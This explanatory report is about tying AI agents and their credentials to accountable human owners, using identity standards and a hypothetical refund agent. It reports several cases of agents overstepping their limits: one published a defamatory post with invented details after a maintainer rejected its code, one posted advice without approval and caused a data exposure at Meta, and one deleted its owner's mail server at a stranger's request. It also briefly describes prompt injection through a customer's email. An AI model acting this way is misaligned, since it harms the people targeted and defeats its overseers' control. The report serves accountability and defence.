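# Assigning AI agents and their credentials to human owners, and what it changes when a guardrail is violated

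## Why an agent's actions are hard to trace to a person

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that chooses and carries out actions through tools, with limited human supervision. An agent might answer customers' emails, change a program's code or pay refunds. To do so, it needs a credential, which is a key, token or certificate that another system accepts as proof of who is acting and what they may do. Organisations that run agents increasingly require a named person to answer for each agent and its credentials, usually the developer who maintains the agent or the product manager who wanted it. Companies have long done something similar for employees' accounts, but agents make this harder because people can create them in minutes. An agent also chooses its actions as it runs, so its owner may learn what it did only afterwards.

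### An agent that nobody claimed

In February 2026, an agent named MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a Python plotting library with about 130 million downloads a month. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it because the project requires a human who understands the change to be involved in any new code. The agent then researched Shambaugh online and published a blog post that accused him of prejudice and insecurity and presented invented details as fact. When Shambaugh gave his account a day later in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026), he had no idea who ran the agent.

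Shambaugh also had nobody to complain to. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that people install on their own computers and connect to a commercial or open model. No company runs these agents centrally, so none could switch this one off. Shambaugh's second post, reprinted in the AI Incident Database as *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), reported that the agent was still active on GitHub, where it had submitted its code, and that no one had claimed it.

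The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February. The operator's statement, also reprinted by the AI Incident Database, described a social experiment in which an agent ran on an isolated virtual machine, had its own accounts, and switched between models from several providers so that no one company could see everything it did. The operator supervised it only through messages of five to ten words, and denied having ordered the attack or read it before publication. When the agent reported that people were reacting badly, the operator told it to act more professional and left it running. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* notes that it is unclear why the agent ran for six days after the post went up.

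A reachable owner probably could not have prevented the first publication, which the operator says went out without review, but could have limited what followed. According to Shambaugh's reconstruction in The Shamblog, the attack came 8 hours into an unbroken 59-hour stretch of activity, so an owner who answered a message that same day could have stopped the agent with most of that stretch remaining. The owner could also have issued a correction, saved the agent's logs and configuration, and taken down the post, which stayed up even after the agent published an apology. After the operator came forward, Shambaugh asked for the agent to be shut down, and the account was inactive by the time he wrote about it.

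Having an owner is not enough, though. This agent's owner heard about the complaints and did almost nothing, and Shambaugh had no way to find that person and press them. Even with the operator's statement, he could only estimate a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without instruction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human wrote it and posed as an agent. He had no logs beyond the agent's activity on GitHub, so he had to argue from clues such as the speed of the posts and the shape of the apostrophes.

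### One refund, followed from start to finish

A company that runs its own agents is better placed to trace their actions, because it controls many of the systems they act on. Whether it can trace an action to a person still depends on how it issued the agents' credentials.

A hypothetical retailer has 400 agents that together make 200,000 tool calls a day. A tool call is a request from an agent to another system, such as to look up an order, send an email or pay a refund. One of the agents handles refunds and needs a supervisor's approval for any refund above 200 euros.

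A customer writes that a coffee machine arrived broken. The agent reads the message, looks up the order and sends the payment system a request to refund 450 euros, along with its credential. The request first passes through a guardrail, an automatic check that allows, blocks or reports an agent's input, output or action under a stated rule. Because 450 euros is over the 200-euro limit, the guardrail blocks the payment and writes an entry in the log. That entry is a flag, a report that the agent may have broken a rule, made before anyone has judged whether it did.

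The flag alone does not show whether the agent broke a rule. Perhaps the machine cost 45 euros and the agent misplaced a decimal point. A reviewer would then record a violation, even though no money left the retailer's account. Or a supervisor may have approved the refund an hour earlier and noted it in a system that the guardrail does not read. Then the agent broke no rule, and the flag is a false positive. To tell these cases apart, someone has to find out which agent sent the request, what information it had, and who asked it to do what. If the retailer's guardrails flag even one call in a thousand, that means 200 such inquiries a day.

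### What the log gives away

How long each inquiry takes depends a good deal on the credential. The same request might leave these entries under three common arrangements.

| Credential the agent uses | Log entry |
|---|---|
| A key that 30 agents share | 14:02:31, refund, 450 EUR, order 88213, key pay-prod-3, blocked |
| An employee's own login | 14:02:31, refund, 450 EUR, order 88213, user m.keller, paid |
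| The agent's own identity | 14:02:31, refund, 450 EUR, order 88213, agent refund-eu, blocked |

Shared keys usually come about innocently, when a developer creates one for the first agent and colleagues copy it for the next 29. The log then shows which key was used but not which agent used it. Thirty agents of average activity together make 15,000 calls a day, around ten a minute, so the time of an entry may match calls from several agents unless all the clocks agree to within seconds. An engineer can search the agents' own records for the order number, if the agents keep such records and the right ones still exist. A commentary in SC Media, a trade publication on computer security, points out that some agents complete a single task and then terminate, so an investigator who arrives hours later has only the evidence that the organisation chose to preserve. If the retailer withdraws the key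 in the meantime, it also stops the 29 other agents.

An employee's login puts a person's name in the log but doesn't show whether that person or an agent acted. Say that Maria Keller in customer service let the agent use her account to clear a backlog. The entry is identical to the one she would have left by paying the refund by hand, so an investigator will call Keller, who may never have heard of order 88213. Worse, a guardrail that sets its limit by account applies Keller's limit to the agent. She may pay refunds of up to 1,000 euros, so the guardrail lets the 450 euros through without raising a flag, as the last word of that row shows.

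An agent identity is an account or identifier that belongs to one agent and isn't shared with any person or other agent. With it, the investigator can read the agent's name in the log and look it up in the agent register, the company's list of agents with their owners, credentials and permissions. There she finds a developer and a product manager to call, who have different duties. This is the best of the three arrangements, but it doesn't identify the requester, the person who told the agent to carry out the task. That might be the customer or a colleague of Keller's who told the agent to refund a whole batch of orders in full.

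An agent's name can also be too coarse to show which copy of it acted. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes the model, the configured agent, the running copy and the authority that a person has delegated to any of these. One configuration may run as thousands of copies at once. If the retailer runs twenty copies of its refund agent under one name, the log does not show which one misbehaved. The paper also describes an attack in which someone takes control of an agent by planting instructions in text it will read, such as a customer's email. The agent's credentials remain valid throughout, so the log would show the right agent and the register would give the right owner, but neither would identify the attacker.

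### Identification, attribution and accountability

Identification establishes which agent acted, and attribution establishes which person is behind it. Accountability means that someone must explain the action, repair the damage and bear the consequences. A company may know which agent acted but not who is behind it, or know who that person is without anyone being accountable for the action.

The agent MJ Rathbun posted under one name from one GitHub account, so anyone could follow its work, but this didn't show who ran it. Shambaugh tried to link the agent to its operator by asking whoever ran it to send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. A matching key would have proved that the sender controlled the account, which is roughly what any credential proves. It would not have revealed the sender's name, and Shambaugh was willing to accept an anonymous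 reply.

The operator's statement gave Shambaugh partial attribution, because someone now said the agent was theirs, but it brought little accountability. The operator explained some things, offered what Shambaugh considered a half-hearted apology and avoided any further consequence by staying anonymous. A company with a complete register can also have attribution without accountability. Its entry for the refund agent might name a product manager who cannot pause the agent, has never seen its logs and does not know that answering for it is part of the job. The company can find the manager's name in seconds, but this does not help the customer with the broken coffee machine. Accountability does not always require attribution, either. The retailer owes that customer the correct refund even if it never works out which employee set up the agent.

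After the attack, the technology news site Ars Technica covered the story in an article containing quotations from Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. The site withdrew the article and admitted the error, and the reporter apologised and took responsibility. Shambaugh, writing in The Shamblog, treats this as a case of the system working, since the more than 1,300 people who commented on the site's statement knew whom to be unhappy with. He is largely right, but the site also had readers and a reputation to lose, unlike an anonymous hobbyist. Knowing who owns an agent makes that person accountable only if someone can impose consequences on them, as an employer ordinarily can.

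### How common each arrangement is

Survey evidence suggests that most organisations have not yet given each agent its own identity. Otsuka and colleagues, who reviewed about 80 sources, write that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as independent identities, and that the rest rely on shared keys (45.6%) or on credentials inherited from people. Both figures come from one survey of more than 900 executives and practitioners, Gravitee's *State of AI Agent Security 2026*. They call for caution, partly because Gravitee sells API management software and so has a commercial interest in the subject.

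The survey's wording is narrower than the review's summary. The 21.9% figure is the share of teams that treat agents as independent, identity-bearing entities. The 45.6% figure is the share that use shared keys when one agent authenticates to another, so it doesn't directly show how agents connect to a payment system. The two figures appear to come from separate questions, so subtracting both from 100 doesn't show that the remaining third of organisations run their agents on employees' logins.

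The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association that publishes security guidance, surveyed organizations about their agents' credentials in a study commissioned by the identity-software company Strata. In it, 44% of respondents said they use or plan to use static keys, which stay valid until someone changes them, and 43% said the same of usernames and passwords. The 44% is not comparable to Gravitee's 45.6%, because it includes planned use and because a static key can belong to a single agent. The survey's more relevant finding is that shared service accounts, which are software accounts that several programs use, were among the most common methods.

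A log entry that names an agent is of limited use if nobody has recorded who owns that agent. Only 21% of the organisations in the Strata survey keep a register of their agents that updates in real time. Another 32% rely on records that lag behind, 32% plan to build a register within a year, and 8% have none. Ownership appears to be even less well documented. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey, just 15% of organisations said that more than three quarters of their agents have defined ownership, while 34% said that only 26 to 50% do. At the retailer, even 50% would leave 200 agents whose flags could not be traced to an owner. Many organisations may need to trace an owner, since only 8% of respondents to the same survey said that their agents never exceed their intended permissions.

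The confusion between people and agents seen with Keller's login also seems widespread. The commentary in SC Media cites another study by the association in which more than two thirds of organisations said they cannot clearly distinguish human activity from that of agents.

These results all come from questionnaires, and nobody inspected the respondents' keys or logs. They also count organisations rather than agents, so a company with one well-managed agent and fifty on a shared key could honestly answer either way. Respondents may also overstate how well they govern their agents. Otsuka and colleagues report that organisations in the Gravitee survey expressed 82% confidence in their ability to govern agents, but on average monitored or secured only 47.1% of those they had deployed. The exact figures deserve little weight, but the direction is the same in every survey and is probably right.

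### From proposal to product

Yonadav Shavit and colleagues at OpenAI described tying agents to people before these surveys, in their December 2023 paper *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*. Under what they called attributability, each agent would carry a unique identifier that leads back to the person it acts for, partly because people are less likely to cause harm if they expect others to trace it to them. Vendors now sell products that do parts of this. Otsuka and colleagues describe products that manage agents' accounts alongside employees', that issue short-lived identities to running software, and that vet an agent much as a bank vets a new customer. The US standards agency NIST has published a concept paper on agent identity, and the Cloud Security Alliance advises organisations to stop treating agents as extensions of their users or service accounts.

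Standards are most developed for proving which software is making a request. They are much weaker on the delegation chain, the sequence from a person through one or more agents to the action taken. Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed protocol that can prove, at the third or fourth step of the chain, which person authorised which agent to do what. If the retailer's refund agent passes the 450-euro request to a payments agent, which passes it to another agent, the log entry may include only the last agent, and not the employee who started the chain.

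## Choosing who answers for an agent

An investigator who wants to know why the retailer's refund agent tried to pay 450 euros could call the developer, the product manager or the colleague of Keller's who may have told it to process that order. Each of them has a line manager and belongs to a team. They know different things, and only some could stop or repair the agent. In a 2025 survey by the software company Asana, cited in ITPro's *How the rise of the AI ‘agent boss’ is reshaping accountability*, a third of 2,025 knowledge workers in the US and UK had no idea whom to contact about a problem with AI.

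### What each candidate knows and can change

The technical owner is the developer who can change the agent's code, configuration and credentials. At the retailer, he can read the agent's instructions and records, replace its key and undo last week's update. The retailer can fairly ask him why the agent requested 450 euros and whether his repair works, but not why the limit is 200 euros or whether customers with broken coffee machines should be dealing with an agent at all. *Ownership at Large* (2020), a paper from Facebook on finding owners for millions of files and other software assets, bases the choice on who is best placed to understand, maintain and develop the asset. That is a good test for a technical owner but a poor one for a business owner, because the person who understands the code best may have no say in whether the agent should exist.

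The business owner, often a product manager, answers for the agent's purpose and whether it should exist. She knows what a wrong refund costs and which errors the retailer has decided to tolerate. She can usually narrow the agent's job or end it, though she can't edit its code. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) uses the term "responsibility anchor" for a person or organisational role with formal authority to accept or reject the remaining risk. The authority to reject matters most, so a product manager whose objection would not delay the launch is not an anchor, even if she is listed in the register.

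Two software company executives quoted in ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?* take a similar view. Donna Wilczek of Basware thinks accountability belongs with whoever owns the process, not whoever was closest to the mistake. Daria Hvizdalova of Make wants a named owner for every important AI workflow, and ITPro adds that this owner needs the authority to change or suspend the workflow. These are opinions rather than findings, but they apply to the product manager who answers for an agent she cannot pause.

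Often only the requester knows what they meant by an instruction. They can withdraw or reword the request but usually can't change the agent. An employee who told the agent to refund a whole batch of orders should explain that instruction, but not why the agent read 45 as 450. If the requester is a customer, the retailer can ask them little beyond what happened to the coffee machine.

Software vendors tend to put much more responsibility on the requester. *Where Accountability Lives* (2026) describes Treude's analysis of fourteen policy documents covering nine AI coding tools. The providers gave users the rights to the output and made them responsible for its correctness, legality and consequences. According to the paper, this arrangement is coherent while a user closely supervises an assistant, but strained once agents plan and carry out larger changes. At the retailer, it would make Keller's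 colleague answer for hundreds of refunds that she had no practical way to check.

A line manager usually knows little about the agent, but knows who is on leave, who has too much work and who missed the training. The manager can also free up the developer's time or give the agent to someone else. The manager is therefore the right person to explain why nobody replied for three days, but not why the agent issued a refund.

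A team's members may together have all of this knowledge. They can explain the team's routines, such as how it divides up flags and who checks a change before release. But each member may expect another to reply.

### How Microsoft divides the job

Microsoft Entra, a system that companies use to manage accounts and access, gives agents their own identities through its Agent ID service. Agent ID is probably the most explicit published scheme for deciding who answers for an agent. It assigns technical administration to owners and business accountability to sponsors, and adds a third role, the manager.

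| | Owner | Sponsor | Manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual holder | Developer or IT professional | Product manager, team lead or other business owner | Person the agent reports to |
| Must the agent have one? | No | Yes, at least one | No |
| Edit credentials | Yes | No | No |
| Disable the agent | Yes | Yes | No |
| Re-enable the agent | Yes | No | No |
| Delete the agent recoverably | Yes | Yes | No |
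| Restore a deleted agent | Yes | No | No |
| Delete the agent permanently | Yes | No | No |

Microsoft's "owner" is what this report calls the technical owner, and its "sponsor" is what this report calls the business owner. Administrators can step in for either. Microsoft's customers have 30 days to restore an agent after a recoverable deletion.

The rule in the row on re-enabling is recent. Microsoft's documentation used to list enabling an agent as something a sponsor could do. *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026), from Entra Diff, a site that tracks changes to that documentation, records the correction in September 2026. Disabling an agent blocks users from reaching it and stops Entra from issuing it tokens, according to Entra Diff's *Manage Agent Identities End User* (2026), and a sponsor then needs an owner or administrator to re-enable it. Letting sponsors disable an agent but not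 re-enable it seems sensible, because a product manager who sees refunds going wrong can stop them but may not be able to tell whether the fault is gone.

This arrangement works less well when an agent has no owner, which Microsoft permits. If the refund agent has only a sponsor and the retailer's product manager disables it by mistake on a Friday evening, refunds stop until she finds an administrator. An agent with a recorded owner may still have no developer responsible for it, because Microsoft lets companies assign a piece of software as the owner so that it can manage agents automatically. A company that wants a person as the technical owner of every agent therefore has to make that rule itself.

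Microsoft's overview of the platform shows that the manager's role applies only to the user account that some agents have for reaching services built for people. A manager sees the agent listed among the people who report to them and can request access for it, but can't disable it. An investigator who found only a manager's name could talk to the manager but would still need to find someone able to disable the agent.

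### When the owner is whoever clicked "create"

Microsoft requires a sponsor when someone creates an agent identity. If a signed-in person creates the identity through an application and names no sponsor, that person becomes the sponsor. The rule ensures that the sponsor field is never empty, but the sponsor may not know what the agent is for.

Suppose a contractor at the retailer runs a script that registers 60 agents for six departments and leaves the sponsor field blank. The contractor becomes the sponsor of all 60, which Entra allows because guest users can be sponsors. If the retailer then looks for agents without a sponsor, it will find none. But the contractor may never have met the people who use those agents, and would have to guess whether a 450-euro refund was normal.

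Microsoft has partly closed this gap. Entra does not automatically make people with agent-administration roles sponsors, so administrators don't become responsible for every agent they set up. When software creates an agent with no person signed in, it must name a sponsor, although a developer could satisfy that rule by putting the same name in every request. Microsoft warns in its deployment guidance that unless a company explicitly assigns sponsors and owners, no human is accountable when an agent misbehaves or needs to be suspended.

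The default suits an agent that an employee builds for their own use, since the same person wanted it, created it and uses it. According to Microsoft, creators often sponsor unpublished agents, while the sponsors of published agents typically come from the teams that use them. A company could therefore accept the default when an agent is created and require a deliberate choice of sponsor before anyone else can use it.

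### Accepting responsibility one act at a time

The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, instead ask a human to take responsibility for each change an AI tool helped to produce, regardless of who owns the tool.

Contributors to the Linux kernel add a "Signed-off-by" line to a patch to certify the Developer Certificate of Origin, a statement that they have the right to submit the code. The kernel documentation's page *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents to add this line, because only a human can legally make the certification. The person who submits the patch must review all the AI-generated code, check the licences and take full responsibility for the contribution. For bug reports, the agent must leave its result for that person to review and never send anything itself.

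The rule came out of the 2025 Maintainers Summit, where Sasha Levin pushed for a documented consensus. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), the maintainers agreed that human accountability was non-negotiable and that contributors should disclose their tools. Under the version released with Linux 7.0, contributors were asked to add an "Assisted-by" tag alongside the sign-off, so that a patch could show both the tool used and the human who accepted the result.

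Having a person sign each change shows who answers for it more clearly than a standing owner can, because the signer has seen the exact change and chosen to submit it. But a human then has to review everything. At 30 seconds each, checking the retailer's 200,000 daily tool calls would take about 1,670 hours a day, which is the working day of more than 200 people. Those reviewers would probably stop reading carefully long before the day ended.

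The rule also depends on the agent's operator to follow it. Matplotlib's similar requirement did not stop MJ Rathbun from submitting its change.

The retailer can use both methods. A supervisor who approves a refund above 200 euros can answer for it if she saw the order and the amount. The standing owners answer for the smaller refunds, which nobody approves, and for setting the limit at 200 euros. They also answer for the agent while it is idle, because its credential still works.

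### What the roles would have meant at Meta

An incident at Meta in March 2026 shows how responsibility can spread across people who each did one part. According to The Information, which first reported it, a software engineer used an in-house agent tool to analyse a technical question that another employee had posted on an internal forum. The agent then posted its answer there without the engineer's approval. An employee followed the advice, which was wrong, and for almost two hours employees could see company and user data they were not authorised to see. Meta rated the incident SEV1, its second-highest severity level, and said that nobody had mishandled user data.

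In The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026), Meta spokesperson Tracy Clayton pointed to the engineer who acted on the agent's answer. Clayton said that the agent had only given an answer, and that the incident would not have happened if the engineer had "known better, or did other checks". Clayton also noted that a disclaimer identified the agent as a bot.

An engineer who changes a system on a colleague's bad advice has to answer for the change, and the same should hold when the advice comes from an agent. But holding only the engineer responsible leaves out everyone who made the bad advice available.

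The engineer who ran the agent, as the requester, would have answered for what it was told to do. If it was told only to analyse the question, the technical owner would have been the one who could explain why it published its analysis, because that person would know whether an approval step had failed or the tool could post freely and merely had instructions to ask first. The business owner would have answered for letting such a tool write to a forum where engineers look for advice they intend to follow, and for relying on a disclaimer to make them careful. The owner of the system that exposed the data could have explained why one employee's mistake opened so much of it.

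The reports do not name a technical or business owner for the tool, so it is unclear whether Meta had recorded either. The Verge could not establish whether the engineer who prompted the agent had planned to post the answer publicly. It is also unclear who followed the advice. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* seems to mean the employee who had asked the question, while The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* refers to "a second employee", who could be the same person or someone else. Outsiders therefore can't judge whether Clayton blamed the right person, though it seems likely that more than one person had something to explain.

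### One named person or a group

The best evidence for naming an individual comes from code review, where one programmer checks another's change before release. Engineers at Meta often asked a whole team for a review, and the company suspected that everyone was waiting for someone else. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (Rigby, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial, run in spring 2023 with 12,500 programmers. When a change had only a team assigned, the trial added one person, picked at random from the three reviewers that Meta's software ranked highest. Time in review fell by 11.6%, with no sign that reviewers were rushing, and Meta adopted the method for all such changes.

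Evidence from code review also supports choosing a group. *Group versus Individual Review Requests* (Kucera, Feitosa and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 66,000 changes to Mozilla's Firefox browser. A third initially went to groups for review and most of the rest to individuals. Changes that went to groups were less likely to break something that had worked before, and reviewers accepted both kinds at almost the same speed. Developers in a focus group said that group requests also spread the work more evenly and gave new reviewers a chance to learn.

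The Mozilla result is weaker evidence of causation because changes weren't assigned at random. The researchers adjusted for the size of a change, the team and many other factors, but the changes that go to groups may still differ in ways the data doesn't capture. The two studies also measured different benefits. Meta's found that naming a person speeds up the response, while Mozilla's suggests that a group may produce a better one, perhaps because the member who knows the code best can step in.

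The two findings conflict less than they seem to, since Meta kept the team and added a named person. That is probably the right arrangement for agents too, although neither study involved them. A review request usually arrives while its author is at work and waiting, but a guardrail may flag an agent at three in the morning, when a single named person would be asleep and someone in a group might be awake.

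Individuals can also be assigned too many agents. At 200 flags a day across the retailer's 400 agents, a product manager with 40 agents would receive 20 a day on average, which may be more than she can look into. Kucera and colleagues note that assigning tasks to individuals risks uneven workloads and abandoned tasks.

Entra lets an agent have both individuals and groups as sponsors, but its owners must be individual accounts, though there can be several. An agent identity can have up to 100 sponsors, including at most five groups, and every member of a sponsoring group gets a sponsor's rights. Microsoft (2026) announced in May that newly assigned groups must be Microsoft 365 groups or groups whose membership follows a rule, such as everyone in the returns department. According to Microsoft's *Add and manage owners and sponsors for agent identities and blueprints*, sponsor rights can take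 up to 24 hours to work after a change to a rule-based group, so an employee who joins the returns department on Monday morning may be unable to disable the refund agent that afternoon.

### An agent that many people use

Amir Ofek, chief executive of the agent-security company aizome, argues that naming one owner doesn't reflect how companies use agents. He told SC Media that many people can use the same finance agent, and that what it may do depends on the combination of the user, the agent and the system it reaches. An owner can't know what each of 300 colleagues asked the agent to do. Ofek sells a product for this problem, but he describes the problem accurately.

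It is a good argument against recording only the owner, but not for leaving the owner out, and the same article recommends that every agent have an accountable human owner. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) distinguishes ownership, which ties an agent to the human responsible for it, from delegation, which gives the agent a temporary right to act. In the paper's example, Alice owns an agent and lets it trade up to $50,000 between two set times. Because the owner issues the delegation in this scheme, a company whose agents take instructions from many employees would also need to record the requester.

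A case in *Agents of Chaos* (2026) shows why it matters to record both an agent's owner and the person who made the request. An agent deleted its owner's entire mail server at someone else's request, without the owner's knowledge or consent. The paper raises, but does not settle, the question of whether responsibility lies with the requester, with the owner, who had not configured access controls, or with others. Recording both names would not settle it either, but the owner knew nothing about the deletion and the requester couldn't fix the access controls, so neither name would be enough alone.

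The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends that organisations record the capacity in which an agent acts, for example independently or on behalf of a specified user. As a rule of thumb, users should not be able to give an agent more permissions than they have themselves. IMDA acknowledges that current identity systems do not handle agents that serve several people with different permissions well.

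The framework is less strict about who the owner should be. IMDA allows an agent's identity to be traced to a supervising agent, a human user or a department. If the owner is a department, its members may wait for someone else to act, as Meta found in its teams. A supervising agent needs an owner too, so a company that allows one should check that the chain ends with a person.

IMDA's advice on dividing the work is more useful. It suggests that senior leaders decide what agents may be used for, that product teams build, test and monitor them, that security teams set the baseline guardrails, and that users follow the policies and report problems. In one of its case studies, PwC Singapore uses three coordinated agents to draft sections of internal reports. A "use case owner" confirms that the application serves a legitimate need, and this person remains accountable for its responsible use.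 A technical group called AI Factory builds and maintains the application, a risk team advises on controls, and the employees who use the drafts review and approve them.

These roles closely match business owner, technical owner and requester. PwC's problem is easier than the retailer's, though, because a person approves every draft before anyone relies on it. The case study also does not measure how well the arrangement works.

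IMDA also advises companies to settle responsibilities with outside suppliers by contract. If the retailer bought its refund agent from a vendor, nobody on its staff could change the code, but the retailer would still need its own technical owner who could change the configuration, withdraw the credential, and knew whom to call at the vendor.

### Naming people for the refund agent

The retailer can choose names for the refund agent in six steps.

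1. Find the person who can end it. Ines Vogel, the product manager for returns, asked for the agent and knows what its mistakes cost. If she needs finance's permission to lower the limit or switch the agent off, the retailer should either give her that authority or name the person in finance who has it.

2. Find the developer who can repair it. The engineer who registered the agent has not touched it since. Daniel Roth has made most of the recent changes and can replace its credential, so he is the technical owner.

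3. Add cover without losing the names. A second developer becomes an owner alongside Roth, and the returns team becomes a sponsor alongside Vogel. The register still shows Vogel and Roth as the people to call first.

4. Record who asked, for every task. This is a customer number when a customer writes in, and an employee's name when an employee gives the instruction. For refunds above 200 euros, the record also includes the supervisor who approved the payment.

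5. Ask Vogel and Roth to accept. Vogel should see what the agent can do and which risks remain, and be free to refuse. Roth should confirm that he has the access and the time. The retailer should repeat this step whenever either of them changes jobs.

6. Walk through a failure before launch. ITWeb's *When AI starts making decisions, who is accountable?*, an opinion piece that also uses a refund agent as its example, suggests asking who would investigate, who would authorise the remedy and who could suspend the agent. The retailer should also ask who could start it again.

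The 450-euro refund is a good test of these assignments. If the agent misplaced a decimal point, Roth explains how it happened and fixes the agent, while Vogel decides whether it may keep paying refunds in the meantime. If Keller's colleague told it to refund a whole batch in full, the colleague explains the instruction and Vogel explains why the agent takes such instructions from employees. If a supervisor approved the 450 euros an hour earlier, she can confirm the amount, and Roth has to find out why her approval didn't reach the guardrail. If Vogel disables the agent on a Friday evening while Roth is on holiday, the second developer can turn it back on.

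## Issuing credentials that lead back to the owner

The retailer's register now lists Ines Vogel and Daniel Roth as the people who answer for the refund agent. An investigator starts with an entry in the payment system's log, and can reach those two names only if the entry contains an identifier to look up in the register. The retailer has to set up that link before the agent first runs. It registers the agent under its owners' names, gives it its own identity, issues it a short-lived credential for each task, and makes every system the agent uses record the same identifiers.

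### Proving which software is running

The register entry comes first because every later step refers to it. The refund agent's entry holds its name (refund-eu), its purpose, the systems it may use, and an owner number (0417) that leads to Vogel and Roth. The retailer's login server should issue credentials only to agents with a complete entry, because some developers will skip registration if they can get a working credential without it.

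The quickest ways to give refund-eu an identity are to paste a key into its configuration or to lend it a person's login, as Keller did. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post on agents' credentials, points out that a pasted key doesn't prove identity, since anyone who gets it can use it, and that people often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. Members of the OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops login standards, report that insurance companies have agents deciding claims while logged in as human adjusters.

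SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is a standard for giving running software an identity without a stored password. A program called SPIRE often issues these identities. When a copy of the refund agent starts, SPIRE checks facts about it that the copy can't easily fake, such as which machine it is on and which software package that machine loaded. If these match what the retailer registered for refund-eu, SPIRE gives the copy a certificate with that name in it. The certificate typically lasts about an hour, and SPIRE replaces it before it expires. Nobody has to handle a secret, so colleagues have none to paste into the next 29 agents.

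*Who is the 'I' in AI?* notes, however, that a SPIFFE certificate identifies infrastructure, such as the machine or container, but not the AI model or its behaviour, and that it has no link to a responsible human. If the retailer's AI supplier replaced the model behind refund-eu, the agent might behave differently under the same certificate. The method also doesn't help much with an agent that an employee runs on a laptop under their own account. NIST warns that such an agent can impersonate the employee and is hard to include in a central register.

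### A token for one task

The certificate proves that the caller is refund-eu, but not who asked for this refund or how large it may be. The retailer can use OAuth, the standard behind many "log in with Google" buttons, to show both. An OAuth token is usually a short text that lists what its holder may do. The login server signs it, so the payment system can detect any later change.

Suppose Jonas Brandt, a colleague of Keller's, tells the refund agent to refund order 88213, and the seventeenth of its twenty copies picks up the task. That copy sends the login server proof that Brandt has logged in, together with proof of its own identity. The server checks that Brandt may request refunds and that refund-eu may pay them, and returns a new token for this task. RFC 8693, the OAuth standard for exchanging one token for another, defines the fields that keep the person and the agent apart. In simplified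 form, the new token looks like this:

```
{
  "iss": "retailer-login",
  "aud": "payments",
  "sub": "j.brandt",
  "act": { "sub": "refund-eu/17" },
  "scope": "refund",
  "order": "88213",
  "max_eur": 200,
  "exp": "14:07"
}
```

The "sub" (subject) field identifies the person on whose behalf the agent acts, and the "act" (actor) field identifies the agent itself. The remaining fields record which server issued the token, which system should accept it, what it permits and when it expires. The retailer added the order number and the 200-euro limit itself, although a newer OAuth extension, Rich Authorization Requests, offers a standard way to include such details.

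If the agent asks for 450 euros and the limit in its token is lower, the payment system can refuse without knowing the retailer's refund policy. If a supervisor then approves the larger amount, the login server can issue a second token with a limit of 450 euros and the supervisor's name. This removes one cause of false positives, because the guardrail finds the approval in the request and doesn't need access to the system where the supervisor noted it.

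Short expiry limits the damage from theft. Someone who steals this token at 14:03 has four minutes to use it, and only on one order. NIST also recommends Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, an OAuth extension that requires the sender to prove it holds a matching private key, so a stolen token can't be used without the key. Issuing short-lived tokens adds modest work for the login server. If an average task takes five tool calls, the retailer's 200,000 daily calls need 40,000 tokens, or about one every two seconds.

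The arrangement works less well when a customer makes the request by email, because the customer hasn't logged in and anyone can write an email in someone else's name. The login server therefore has no basis for naming the customer in the "sub" field. It can instead issue a token with refund-eu as the subject, while the agent records the customer's number separately as an unverified claim.

### Adding the owner

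The token names Brandt because he asked for the refund, and refund-eu because it is carrying out the task. It doesn't name Vogel or Roth. RFC 8693 has no field for the person who answers for an agent, which is understandable, since the payment system can approve or refuse a payment without that information.

The retailer can leave the owner out of the token and have investigators look up refund-eu in the register. This is simple and keeps the owner's details in one place, but the register normally shows the current owner. If Vogel changes jobs in March and someone examines a January refund in May, the register will show her successor's name unless it keeps a dated history.

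Alternatively, the login server can copy the owner number, 0417, into every token. Each log entry then preserves the number that applied at the time. Systems normally ignore fields they don't recognise, so the retailer still has to configure its own to record this one. Doing both seems best, with the register as the authority on whom to call now and the log as evidence of who was responsible for the agent when the entry was made. If 0417 stands for a role and not a particular pair of people, the register needs the dated history even when the tokens carry the number.

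With these additions, the payment system's entry for the coffee machine grows from an agent's name to something like this:

```
14:02:31, refund, 450 EUR, order 88213, blocked,
requester j.brandt, agent refund-eu, copy 17,
owner 0417, task 5521, token 9c41
```

The task number is the same in the order system, the email system and the agent's own records, so an investigator can find all the records of this refund with one search. The last item is the token's serial number. The log should not contain the token itself, because anyone with read access could copy it and try to use it before it expires. The agent should also not be able to edit these logs, because a compromised agent could remove the evidence.

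How often to record this information is a separate choice. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes systems that identify the agent once per session, at every call or in every message. More frequent records make it easier to tie an action to an agent, but they also let a service learn more about everything the agent does. A retailer needs a record of each call when an agent makes payments, but one record per session is enough when it looks up opening hours.

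### When the refund agent calls another agent

To move the money, the refund agent passes the request to a second agent, payout, which chooses between a card refund and a bank transfer and then calls the system for that method. Ideally, payout repeats the exchange at the login server, presenting the token it received and proof of its own identity. It gets back a token that still has Brandt as the subject but has payout as the actor, with refund-eu nested inside.

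The retailer set up the payout agent two years ago, before it started using tokens, and gave it a permanent key for the bank. Card refunds can be traced to the owner through the credentials, but bank transfers made with that key can't.

| Call | "sub" | "act" | Whom the log leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| refund-eu asks payout to pay | j.brandt | refund-eu | Brandt, and the owners of refund-eu |
| payout calls the card system with an exchanged token | j.brandt | payout, with refund-eu inside | Brandt, and the owners of both agents |
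| payout calls the bank with its own key | none | none | The owners of payout |

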